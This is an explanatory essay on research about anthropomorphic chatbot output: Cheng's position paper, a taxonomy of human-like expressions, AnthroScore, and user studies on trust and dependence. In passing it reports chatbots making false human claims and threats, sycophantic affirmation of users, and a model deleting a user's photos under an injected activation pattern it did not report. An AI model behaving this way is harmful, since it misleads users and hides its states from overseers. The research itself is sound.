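# Myra Cheng's position that human-like AI behavior is a source of harm

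## What the paper argues and how strongly

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, such as a car that "refuses" to start. People do this especially easily with things that produce fluent language, because until a few years ago only people could. Chatbots write their replies with a language model, an AI system trained to predict text, and the replies often read as if a person had written them. Some include statements that only a person could truthfully make, such as claims about having a child or eating pizza.

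Myra Cheng, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford University, works on the social risks of human-like AI. In October 2024 she posted a short position paper with Alicia DeVrio and Lisa Egede of Carnegie Mellon University, and Su Lin Blodgett and Alexandra Olteanu of Microsoft Research in Montréal, who worked in a group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. A second version, *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), made the case to researchers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that also publishes blog posts. The title comes from a reply in which Pi, a chatbot made by Inflection AI, invited a user to consider it a "cyber BFF", or best friend forever.

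### Human-like to whom?

Cheng and her coauthors call a system's behavior anthropomorphic when people perceive its output as human-like, regardless of what the system is like inside. They explain in a footnote that they avoid phrases such as "human-like AI" and "agentic systems" because these would place the human quality in the machine itself, and they add that a stone does not become human just because somebody perceives it that way.

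This is a sensible place to start. People grow attached to a chatbot because of how its text reads, whether or not it is conscious, so researchers can study the attachment without first settling the question of machine consciousness.

In a later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish anthropomorphism, a person's act of interpretation, from anthropomorphic design, the deliberate addition of cues such as a name, a voice or first-person speech. Anthropomorphic behavior, as the position paper defines it, differs from both because it is a property of the output and need not be intended. An output counts as anthropomorphic only because of how a reader reacts to it.

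A drawback of the definition is that what counts as human-like depends on the reader, so the same sentence can stop counting within a few years. In the Stanford lecture *Measuring and controlling anthropomorphism*, Cheng called anthropomorphism "a moving target" and quoted participants in a study of chatbot replies. One thought the word "I" was inherently human but allowed that this "could be different someday". Another no longer found a friendly opening line very human-like, because so many AI systems produce one.

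### The argument, step by step

The first premise is that human-like output is common, whether developers intend it or it results from how they build and train their systems. The examples in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* include AI systems' claims to have tried pizza, to have fallen in love and to be better than humans. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), which the same five authors wrote with Solon Barocas, later explained that developers often add human-like features to raise engagement, comfort or trust, but that a system trained on large quantities of human writing can seem human even if nobody intended it to.

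The evidence for this premise is a set of examples, without a count of how common they are. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) took up the idea in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* and sorted ChatGPT's replies into 17 kinds of human-like behavior. Their material included 2,000 replies from logged conversations, but they chose half of these for containing words such as "I", "you" and "we", and they added replies to prompts written to elicit such behavior. Their sample therefore shows how varied the behavior is, but it is a poor guide to how often it occurs. Still, few people who have used a chatbot would dispute the premise.

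The authors also argue that human-like output may cause harms that people can miss when they focus on more familiar ones: users may become emotionally dependent on a system, developers may simulate a person's likeness without consent, and some people may be dehumanized. Their example of a familiar harm is unfairness. A companion chatbot could pass an audit of whether it serves men and women equally well even if it left both groups equally dependent on it.

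Cheng and her coauthors conclude from these premises that nobody can thoroughly map the social impacts of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) without mapping those of anthropomorphic AI. That inference is close to undeniable, since a map that omits some of the impacts is incomplete. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the premise about risk, and mainly on whether human-likeness has distinct effects. Long before chatbots, people overrelied on impersonal software, following its output even when it was wrong. If they trust a dry, confident paragraph as readily as a warm, chatty one, studying the warmth will add little to our understanding of overreliance.

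Evidence on that point was thin when the paper was written, and later evidence has been mixed. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports experiments with users in several parts of the world. More human-like design led people to see the system in more human terms, but it did not override their judgment of whether the AI could help them or shared their goals, and its effects on engagement and trust diverged. This counts against the assumption that each added human-like feature increases trust. It also shows why the research was worth doing, since nobody could have predicted the result from the design alone.

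Cheng and her co-authors also called the subject "vastly overlooked, understudied, and under-specified" in 2024. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise reported that anthropomorphism was not a primary consideration in the release of public models and that there were few ways to evaluate it. But psychologists, roboticists and specialists in human-computer interaction had studied it for decades, as the position paper acknowledges, so the complaint is really about the people who build and test models. The complaint is also dated. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, mention more than 1,300 Google Scholar results on human-like chatbots for 2024 and 2025 alone, though only 22 studies met their criteria for ethically oriented work.

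### The comparison with fairness

Cheng and her coauthors expect attention to anthropomorphic behavior to bring benefits similar to those that came from making fairness a central concern in AI research. They say that focus gave the field clearer concepts of how a system can be unfair, better tools for measuring and reducing unfairness, and deeper debate about assumptions and trade-offs.

Part of that has already happened, for both concepts and tools. Freire and colleagues sort 21 concerns into five groups, and Ferrario and colleagues find that authors largely agree on defining anthropomorphism as a kind of attribution but disagree widely about how to measure it. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) compiled an inventory of ways to make output less human-like. Cheng also helped build two metrics, HumT for the tone of a text and AnthroScore for the way writers describe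 a technology.

AnthroScore gives a fair idea of what such measurement can and cannot do. The program hides the word for the system in a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun belongs in the gap. The score is

log [ P("he" or "she") / P("it") ],

so anything above zero means that a human pronoun fits better. One of the examples in Cheng's lecture is a sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think" and make elementary mistakes. It scores 1.9, which makes a human pronoun nearly seven times as likely as "it", although the writer was denying the machine a mind. The metric registers how a sentence frames its subject, and that can differ from what the writer believes. (AnthroScore also came out before the position paper, which therefore can't take credit for it.)

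The comparison with fairness research fails in one respect. Researchers disagree about how to define unfairness, but it is bad under any of their definitions. Human-likeness is not bad by definition, and the authors themselves think that "please" and "you're welcome" might be desirable in some settings. The baseline is also less clear. Many fairness questions have equal treatment as a natural comparison, but because language is itself human, it is hard to specify a less human-like alternative. The authors worry that attempts to do so could entrench harmful ideas about whose language counts as human. The history of fairness research therefore gives some reason to expect that studying human-likeness will be fruitful, but no reason to think that systems should be made less human-like.

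### Four directions and a second version

The authors ask AI researchers for work in four directions:

- Researchers need clearer concepts of what makes output seem human, because a single sentence can do so for several reasons and each may lead to a different harm.
- They need precise terms for these systems, free of meanings carried over from human life that do not fit software.
- They need to find out which interventions (changes to a system's output meant to make it less human-like or less harmful) actually work, since some can backfire.
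- They need to question the assumptions and practices that produce human-like output in the first place, including training on people's preferences that ignores the difference between what suits a human speaker and what suits a machine.

The 2025 version keeps this thesis and makes it more concrete with a figure of example behaviors, ranging from explicit claims to be human, to claims of physical experience, to statements suggestive of emotion or reasoning. It also criticizes "sycophancy" and "hallucination", two standard names for faults in AI output, because they imply human intent. (Cheng has kept using "sycophancy", including in a study with others that was the cover story of *Science* in March 2026.) The most serious addition is a sentence about news reports of users who killed themselves or became emotionally dependent on a chatbot. These reports are good grounds for investigating,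 but they can't show how often this happens or whether a less human-like system would have changed the outcome.

### How much the argument supports

The paper concludes that researchers must study anthropomorphic behavior. Showing that the behavior is harmful on balance would also require evidence of how often the harms occur, how much of each is due to human-likeness, what users gain from it, and how a plainer system would affect the same people. Cheng and her coauthors ran no experiment and estimate none of these, but they don't claim to show net harm. They write "without making hard-and-fast claims about the merits (or the lack thereof)" of such systems, say that the effects "may" follow, and want tools for reducing the behavior where people consider it undesirable.

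The paper's tone still leans against human-like behavior. When it raises the question of which behaviors might be desirable, it adds "if any at all" in parentheses.

Cheng's wider work is more measured than that aside suggests. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) applied a version of AnthroScore to the abstracts of computer-science papers. Among abstracts on large language models, the share with at least one anthropomorphic sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. They think researchers rely too heavily on anthropomorphic thinking, but they credit it with advances such as prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step, and they ask for "a both-and, rather than an either-or approach".

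### The objection about neglected benefits

Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, criticize research on anthropomorphism for focusing on risk and giving designers little guidance. They propose that designers adjust how human-like a system is to fit its real abilities, its purpose and the user's culture. The benefits they list are realistic training environments in education, better adherence and more empathy in online health consultations, stronger therapeutic relationships in psychiatry, and legal tools that non-experts can use.

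They are right that research focuses more on risks than benefits, at least in ethics. Ferrario and colleagues searched for words such as "benefit", "opportunity" and "advantage" as well as "risk" and "harm", and still found that the studies were mostly about risk.

The evidence for the benefits is weaker. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no user studies, and some of their citations do not support the benefits they claim. For psychiatry, they cite PATIENT-ψ, a system in which language models play patients so that mental health professionals can practice. This may well be valuable, but it is not evidence that a human-like chatbot forms a better bond with someone who is ill.

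*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review, offers firmer support. It lists a randomized trial in which a therapy chatbot relieved symptoms in the short term, and experiments in which AI companions reduced loneliness in some settings. The studies vary widely in quality. A trial showing that a chatbot helps also does not by itself show that its human-like manner is the reason. To test that, researchers would have to compare it with a less human-like version that gives the same advice.

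Research outside ethics reports more favorable results for human-like AI. Ferrario and colleagues summarize a review of consumer research that found mostly positive effects, and a meta-analysis across many domains that found a small positive effect on average. But many of these positive outcomes are things like trust and rapport. More trust is good for the user when the system is reliable, but moves them toward overreliance when it is wrong. The same measurement can therefore appear as a benefit in a marketing journal and as a risk in an ethics paper.

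Xiao and colleagues do not cite the position paper, although they cite several of its companion papers and recommend HumT and AnthroScore to designers. One reply to them is that the position paper never ruled out benefits. Blodgett, in a talk about *Dehumanizing Machines*, named creative writing as a setting where human-like behavior may be desirable. I think this reply only half succeeds, because the social impacts the paper names are all bad, and none of its four directions includes measuring what users gain. By the paper's own reasoning, an account of impacts that omits the good ones is also incomplete.

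Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) raise a sharper objection in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. They accept that the harms are real but argue that institutions have turned a varied body of research into a single message that people who relate to an AI system are making a mistake. They say this message harms neurodivergent users and people in crisis most. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users, critics took the protests as proof of unhealthy dependence, while Bye and Kuhlmann take them as testimony about something people had lost. They see the same presumption against users in China's 2026 rules on anthropomorphic services and in 2025 laws in California and New York.

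The position paper is less exposed to this charge than much of the field. It locates the problem in the output and the practices that produce it, and its definition doesn't treat perceiving a text as human-like as an error. But it lists emotional dependence among the harms without saying how to distinguish it from an attachment that benefits someone, and Bye and Kuhlmann's users would want to know who decides which is which.

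## Which AI behaviors seem human and how to describe them

Researchers need to tell human-like behaviors apart before they can judge which ones help people and which harm them. *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* gives four kinds of example to start from: claims to be human ("I think I am human at my core", from Google's LaMDA), claims of physical experience, statements that suggest emotion ("I love you", from Microsoft's Bing Chat), and statements that suggest thought ("I find myself pondering questions", from Anthropic's Claude 3).

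Claims of the first two kinds are easy to check, because no chatbot is a person or has a mouth. The other two are harder. For example, whether a program can ponder a question depends partly on what "ponder" means, and much of the argument over terminology is about such words.

### Nineteen types of expression

The same five authors published a much finer classification at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. For *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected chatbot outputs that somebody had publicly described as human-like or harmful. They searched news articles, social media and research papers, ten sources at a time, until they found no new types. This gave them 50 sources, 395 outputs (each paired with the user's message) and 3,954 annotations. At least two authors annotated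 each output, and they compared their categories with earlier lists.

The outputs averaged about ten annotations each. The authors wanted to catch anything that some reader might find human-like, so they counted greetings, exclamation marks and fillers such as "well" and "so".

They offer five "lenses", or broad things to look for in an unfamiliar output:

- internal states: any hint of inner experience, such as a desire
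- social positioning: a claimed relationship or a place in a community
- materiality: a body, or experiences that would require one
- autonomy: decisions, intentions and moral judgments
- communication skills: handling a conversation as a person would

The 19 types are more specific. DeVrio and colleagues present them as a single list, but they fall roughly into five groups.

| Group | Type of expression | What the text suggests | Example output |
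|---|---|---|---|
| Mind and self | Intelligence | Thinking, understanding or remembering | "I am very introspective" |
| | Self-assessment | Judging its own abilities and mistakes | "My previous response was an error on my part" |
| | Self-awareness and identity | A sense of what it is | "I am, in fact, a person" |
| | Self-comparison | A sense of how it differs from others | "I've never experienced loneliness as a human does" |
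| | Personality | Character traits | "I'm being honest and gossipy" |
| | Perspectives | Opinions, preferences or wants | "I don't think Microsoft has made a mess of Bing" |
| Feelings and inner life | Emotions | Feelings, including empathy | "Feeling bored" |
| | Vulnerability | A capacity for hurt or fear | "Don't use or manipulate me" |
| | Right to privacy | Secrets it may keep | "They are asking me to reveal information about myself" |
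| | Pretense and authenticity | An inner state that its words match or hide | "I'm pretending to be Bing" |
| Dealings with people | Relationships | Social ties | "You are one of my favorite users" |
| | Reciprocation | Sharing or mirroring the user's experience | "Someone also refused me today" |
| | Agreeableness or disagreeableness | Warmth and compliance, or opposition | "Why are you so stubborn?" |
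| Plans and rules | Intention | Aims and plans | "I try to be respectful and polite" |
| | Morality | A sense of right, wrong and duty | "I have a duty to serve the users of Bing Chat" |
| | Conventionality | Awareness of social norms | "You have to respect the authority of GMT" |
| Body, time and style | Embodiment | A body of some kind | "I sit quietly for a while every day" |
| | Anticipation, recall and change | Awareness of past and future | "I'm always learning and improving" |
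| | Deliberate language manipulation | Choices of style | "Whatcha up to?" |

Some of these types include outputs that deny being human. For example, "I'm just a language model!" also suggests that the system can assess itself, which is one reason disclosure (telling users that they are dealing with an AI) is harder to word than it looks. Hedges such as "not quite sure" can warn a user that an answer may be wrong, but they can also make the system seem a good judge of its own limits.

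A less human claim may be more misleading. One user responded to a chatbot's "let's grab brunch" by pointing out that it was an AI. Bing Chat's output included a claim to have watched a developer through a laptop webcam. DeVrio and colleagues suggest that people may find this claim easier to believe because it describes a much less human body.

### One sentence, two possible harms

An output from Claude quoted in the position paper shows why such fine distinctions might matter. Claude wrote about "heartfelt exchanges like this one" and continued, "it FEELS authentic and significant to me". One reader may notice the emotion, and if the system seems to have feelings about the conversation, the user may come to depend on it emotionally. Another may notice the self-awareness, since the text refers to an "I" that examines its own experience and finds it authentic. According to *I Am the One and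 Only, Your Cyber BFF*, that reading could lead people to expect too much of the system or to believe they are talking to a human.

A developer who wanted to prevent both harms would have to change more than the emotional words. "I have examined this exchange and consider it authentic" is colder, which might satisfy a developer who worried only about emotional dependence, but it suggests just as much self-awareness.

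Pairing each reading with a harm is still a hypothesis. Apparent self-awareness might also deepen an attachment, and apparent emotion might also convince someone that a person is typing. DeVrio and colleagues deliberately left the link between expressions and harms to later research.

### What the taxonomy leaves open

DeVrio and colleagues don't rank the types in their taxonomy, so readers can't tell from it whether a claim to have a body makes a system seem more human than a moral judgment does, or whether two types together have a stronger effect than either alone. They propose experiments on both questions. Readers can't answer either question from the paper's counts, because the researchers chose the outputs for being striking.

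The sample has other limits. All the outputs are public and in English, and 90% of the sources date from 2022 to 2024. Fifteen of the 50 concern Bing Chat, whose strange replies made news in early 2023, so threats and declarations of love are probably more common in the sample than in ordinary use. The authors also note that they are used to standard American English and may have treated it as the norm.

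A deeper difficulty is that language has no non-human baseline, so any line between more and less human-like text separates some ways that people write from others. DeVrio and colleagues write that "human language is what is used by humans, not the other way around." They ask what calling emotional language "more human" implies about people who use less of it, and add that judgments about standard language often track judgments about social groups.

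They argue for this risk without documenting a case of it. The finding that emotional text reminds readers of a person doesn't imply that someone who writes flatly is less human. But it is easy to draw that conclusion, particularly once a metric such as HumT scores each text for its human-like tone. Naming the specific feature ("this reply claims to have feelings"), which the 19 types help with, avoids most of the problem.

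### The dispute over "sycophancy" and "hallucination"

The position paper also asks researchers to be careful with their own wording. Both versions quote a 1985 lecture in which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that anthropomorphism was rampant in computing and that the science suffered from it. The 2025 version extends this complaint to "hallucination", used for output that is made up, and "sycophancy", used for output that flatters or agrees too much. The authors object that both words hint at intent and hide the link between the output and the mechanism behind it. A footnote tentatively traces "sycophancy" to a blog post by the chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

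Ibrahim and Cheng develop the objection by tracing hallucination to how language models predict the next piece of text, the same process that produces true sentences. They also worry that engineers who think of sycophancy as a weakness of character may try to fix it with prompts about independence and self-assertion and overlook causes that have no human counterpart.

This warning is reasonable, but Ibrahim and Cheng overstate part of it. They write that readers label an output a hallucination because it isn't useful to them, not because it is incorrect, but an invented court case is incorrect whether or not it is useful.

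Cheng's own work shows how hard it is to avoid the terms. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*) uses "sycophancy" throughout. It also introduces "social sycophancy" for output that affirms the user's actions, perspectives or self-image, even when the output rejects what the user literally said. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts the user but still validates them.

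Their measurement doesn't assume that the model has a motive. They take the replies that clearly affirm or clearly decline to affirm what the user did, and calculate the share that affirm it. "Excessive affirmation" would describe this accurately, but other researchers search for "sycophancy" and newspaper readers understand it. A clear definition also removes most of the danger in using the word. Ibrahim and Cheng criticized it again in the July 2026 version of their paper, four months after the *Science* study.

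### Counting anthropomorphic descriptions

In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) used their pronoun metric to measure how common such language is among researchers. For a longer text, they average the score over every sentence that mentions the system. As a check, two of the authors labeled 400 sentences by hand without seeing the scores, and the sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average.

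They then scored about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics from 2007 to 2023, and another 55,000 from computational linguistics. Anthropomorphism rose over time in both collections, and papers about language models had more of it than other papers. News headlines about the research scored higher than the abstracts.

The rise began from a low level. In a random sample of the sentences, the average score was −3.28, which means a non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely as a human one. Part of the rise also reflects the growing number of machine-learning papers. Among the ten most popular categories in the larger collection, only machine learning became more anthropomorphic over time. One of the verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences is "learn", which is a technical term in that field. Still, some of the wording would be easy to change. Cheng and colleagues suggest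 writing that a model performs poorly in some setting instead of writing that it "struggles", and the change loses no meaning.

The later count by Ibrahim and Cheng, of abstracts with at least one anthropomorphic sentence, shows a rise beyond work on language models too. Among computer-science abstracts that mention a system, network or model, the share went from 34% to 40% in two years. (An abstract with more sentences about a model has more chances to qualify, so some of the increase could come from longer abstracts.)

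They think the words matter less than the assumptions behind them, and they challenge five:

- Human-like methods are the best way to train models. Models might do better if they processed text as raw bytes instead of pieces of words, or reasoned in their internal numerical states instead of in sentences.
- Models must reason about human values to be safe. Developers could instead write detailed specifications for each role, or borrow methods from engineering that keep a system's output within fixed bounds.
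- Tests made for people are a good measure of models. Researchers could design tests around faults peculiar to text prediction, such as sensitivity to how common a task is in the training data.
- Human-like behavior deserves human-like judgments about intention. A deceptive output could be role-play that the prompt and the training data explain.
- People's conversations with models work like conversations with other people. Forms and guided steps might show users more clearly what a system can do.

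The use of word pieces is weak evidence of anthropomorphic thinking, because engineers adopted them largely to handle rare words and shorten the text a model must process. The second and fourth points are stronger. Developers train models on text in which an AI describes its commitment to being good, and researchers may later treat a model's expressions of discomfort as a sign of what is going on inside it. Ibrahim and Cheng note that such expressions could simply be habits of phrasing from training.

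### Does the wording change what the public thinks?

Critics of anthropomorphic descriptions of AI usually assume that such language misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 815 people in the United States in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles on either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited each article into two versions. One version included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

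The wording made little or no difference. The researchers looked at 13 outcomes, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and so can support "no effect" rather than just fail to find one. When data for both technologies were combined, the evidence favored no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other.

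A fifth group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward they thought worse of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing, so a single sitting can change opinions. The result on safety testing is less certain because the questions about it differed before and after the reading. The main comparison doesn't have this problem because both groups answered the same questions.

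The experiment took one sitting, averaging under an hour, and Hou and colleagues say years of exposure might have a larger effect. Their participants had presumably been reading about AI that "thinks" and "learns" for years, and one plainer article could hardly undo that. The study also examines the effects of how people write about AI, not the effects of chatbots claiming feelings in their own output, which is the position paper's main concern. But anyone who says that words like "understand" distort public opinion now needs evidence from longer exposure.

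### Are mental terms always a mistake?

Some philosophers object that banning mental terms would settle an open question by choice of vocabulary. Researchers could follow the advice on precise terms in *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* only if they knew which human meanings do not fit AI systems. The paper also calls a friendly statement from an AI hollow because the system lacks "meaningful commitment or intent". That is a claim about what the system is like inside, and such claims were deliberately left out of the paper's definition of anthropomorphic behavior.

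Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, and three coauthors defend a moderate version of the objection in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling et al., 2025). They think that people who talk with a coherent and knowledgeable system have some reason to credit it with a mind unless there is specific evidence against it. The paper examines two common kinds of counterevidence. The first is failure on simple tasks, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They reply that a model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. They add that people also make systematic mistakes without anyone concluding that they can't think. The second is a causal explanation of the behavior that doesn't mention a mind. *Deflating Deflationism* grants that both arguments have some force but says they tend to beg the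 question, because they assume that a system which works in this way cannot also have beliefs.

They conclude that people may sometimes speak of a model's knowledge, beliefs and desires in a sense that doesn't require its states to be just like ours. They urge more caution about consciousness.

That distinction fits the evidence better than a rule for or against all mental terms. A model that answers new questions about chemistry correctly has passed a fair test of knowledge, in at least one ordinary sense of the word. The sentence "I felt hurt" is much weaker evidence of pain, because a system trained on human writing would probably produce it whether or not it felt any.

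Researchers have begun to test whether a model's statements about itself depend on its internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used "concept injection", which adds the pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, and then asked the model about its own state. The answers were accurate only some of the time. Lindsey counts an answer as introspective only if the internal state also caused it. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer (the usual design of a language model) only because developers trained it to do so.

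*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers further evidence of such a causal link. Its experiments changed only the hidden activity, kept the visible text the same, and identified internal components that influence whether a model reports the change and where. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, and it calls the results as a whole "mixed".

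Earlier researchers had found a pattern of activity that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added this pattern to three open models while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials, although a simple classifier could distinguish the pain pattern from the sadness pattern almost perfectly using the models' internal activity. The pattern also changed the models' behavior. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials with the pain pattern and at most 29% with the sadness pattern.

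So a state can affect a model's behavior without appearing in what the model says about itself. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's claims or denials about its feelings as reliable. The result doesn't show that the models were in pain. When Ferrara had one of them complete sentences ending in "I feel", the pattern produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but no words for physical pain. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

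"Pain" is therefore a questionable name for the pattern, and "introspection" raises similar doubts. *Latent Introspection* (2026) handles these doubts well. It defines introspection narrowly, as a report that is caused by an internal state and that outsiders could not make without special access, and it offers "concept-specific intervention reporting" as another name for what it measures. The longer name is more exact, but it would mean little to readers who haven't read the definition, and those who have can understand "introspection" just as well.

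## How human-like behavior could harm people and what studies have found

In the proposed account, human-like output leads to harm in four steps: the output suggests a human trait, the user attributes that trait to the system, the user's beliefs or behavior change, and the change harms someone. For example, a companion app might tell a user that it missed them. The user takes this for affection, feels guilty about time spent away from the app, and cancels dinner with friends to keep it company.

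The process can stop at any step. The user may read "I missed you" as a stock phrase, or may enjoy it without changing any plans. Even spending one evening at home with a chatbot may do no harm. Evidence that people see a chatbot as human-like therefore does not show that it harms them.

### Eight harms to users

In the Stanford lecture, Cheng lists nine potential adverse impacts of human-like language, eight of which mainly affect the user. The table gives an example of how each might come about.

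| Harm | What the user might see in the system | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened sense of agency | Better judgment than the user's own | The user no longer feels in charge of personal decisions |
| Misplaced moral responsibility | Intentions and a conscience | The user blames the chatbot for bad advice and overlooks the company |
| Inflated expectations | Real understanding of a subject | The user gives it a task it can't do |
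| Overreliance | Expertise or sincerity | The user follows a wrong answer |
| Deception | A person | The user believes a human is typing |
| Private disclosures | Discretion | The user reveals a diagnosis, which the company stores |
| Emotional dependence | Affection | The user can't get through a bad day without it |
| Devalued human contact | A friend with no needs of their own | Real friends come to seem demanding |

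These harms overlap. Inflated expectations can lead to overreliance, because someone who thinks a chatbot understands medicine has a reason to follow its medical advice even when it is wrong. In *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF*, Cheng and her coauthors suggest that outputs claiming feelings, understanding or free will may erode people's sense of agency, and that people might then hold the system morally responsible, overestimate it or overrely on it. They cite earlier work for these links.

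People may not always blame a machine more when they credit it with a mind. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, mention a 2019 study of a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian. People who thought the car had a more sophisticated mind blamed it less. But a car is quite different from a chatbot that claims to have feelings, so the finding may not apply to chatbots.

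### Harms to people who never use the system

The position paper also includes a harm missing from the lecture's list, the use of a system to imitate a person or group without consent. For example, someone could build a chatbot from a former partner's messages and talk to it without the partner knowing. This harm depends on how closely the output resembles a particular person, not on any mistake by the user, who may know that the chatbot is an imitation.

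Dehumanization, the ninth impact in the lecture, means that people come to devalue human abilities or human life in general. Freire and colleagues argue that people who find human traits in machines may come to think of other people as more machine-like. A 2023 study described by Guingrich and Graziano offers some experimental support. People watched a video of a robot either dancing or moving objects, and those who saw it dance were afterward more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers. But the study measured what people would condone, which may differ from how they treat service workers, and conversational text may not have the same effect as a dancing robot.

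### Does human-like design make a chatbot seem human?

In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Robin Schimmelpfennig and three researchers at Google tested the early steps of the process with 3,500 people in ten countries. In their first study, 1,100 people chatted with GPT-4o for four or five minutes about everyday topics such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and it had instructions not to claim human characteristics. Even so, 68% rated it as humanlike and 75% as conscious.

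The participants also explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% wrote about the flow of the conversation, 24% about whether the chatbot understood their perspective and 23% about how fast it responded. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers, and its labels matched those of human coders only moderately well. Still, the small number who mentioned consciousness suggests that many people who choose "conscious" on a questionnaire mean something weaker than that the chatbot has experiences.

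The second study was an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. It had a 2 × 2 design, which means that the researchers varied two things independently and so created four versions of the chatbot:

- Design: one setting had a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal tone and varying response times. The other had a robot emoji and quick, neutral replies.
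- Sociability: one setting was warm and empathetic and asked follow-up questions. The other kept to facts and the task.

On a five-point scale from machine-like to humanlike, people rated the chatbot with both human-like settings 0.386 points higher than the version with neither (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Human-like design alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181, so the effects were roughly additive. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly, which counts against the idea that a friendly manner alone inflates expectations.

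The fully human-like version scored significantly higher on anthropomorphism in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. These results don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that human-like design increased anthropomorphism "across all sampled countries".

The design may still have worked in those three countries, because only about 100 people per country used each version. If ratings varied about as much as in the first study, samples of that size would miss an effect of 0.386 in two or three countries out of six, even if the effect were the same everywhere. The experiment provides good evidence of a modest average effect, but only weak evidence about how it differs between countries.

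### When explicit human claims backfire

The experiment changed the chatbot's manner, but the most striking examples in the position paper are explicit claims, such as a chatbot saying it has a child. *COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) tested such claims by having a language model write both sides of 2,240 conversations. In most of them, the chatbot was told to show one of 13 "companionship behaviors", which included validating the user's feelings, claiming emotions or a body, mentioning a relative and implying a romance with the user. In others, it had no such instruction, or was told to dismiss the user's feelings or to point out that it was an AI.

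People then read the conversations and rated the chatbot, with 628 raters in an American study and 3,646 in a second study covering the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria. In the larger study, the companionship behaviors made the chatbot seem less human and less likable, and lowered both emotional trust and trust in its competence. The average drops were tiny, between 0.03 and 0.06, but all four were statistically significant.

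Claims about relationships were among the behaviors that lowered all four ratings. A chatbot that calls a stranger "my darling" or mentions a conversation with its sister is saying something obviously false, which readers may have found insincere. But in the American study, reminders that the chatbot was an AI also made it less likable and lowered trust in its competence, so readers weren't simply rewarding honesty.

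So an output can suggest a human trait without leading people to attribute that trait to the chatbot. Together, the two projects suggest that an easy conversational manner does more to make a chatbot seem human than a false claim about its life. They are not fully independent, since Mark Díaz of Google worked on both. The main reason for caution is that the raters in the second project were reading somebody else's chat. A pet name that bothers an onlooker may please a person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Anthis and colleagues recognize this problem and warn against drawing direct conclusions about users.

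### Trust and wrong answers

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured trust with a game as well as with questions. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. People sent almost exactly as much to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small differences, so the result is evidence that human-like design had little effect on trust in this game.

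People did engage more with the most human-like version, sending it more messages by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effects also seemed to vary by country. Brazilians who used more human-like versions were more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with human-like design but low sociability had the opposite effect on all three. The researchers rightly call these country comparisons exploratory, because the groups were small.

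The trust game is a poor test of overreliance. Participants decided how much money to risk on an AI whose goal, according to the instructions, was to maximize its own points. A person could be wary of such an AI and still accept a chatbot's confident statement about which country has the most forest.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with answers from either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional words and an opening "Amazing question!" Three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further or look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

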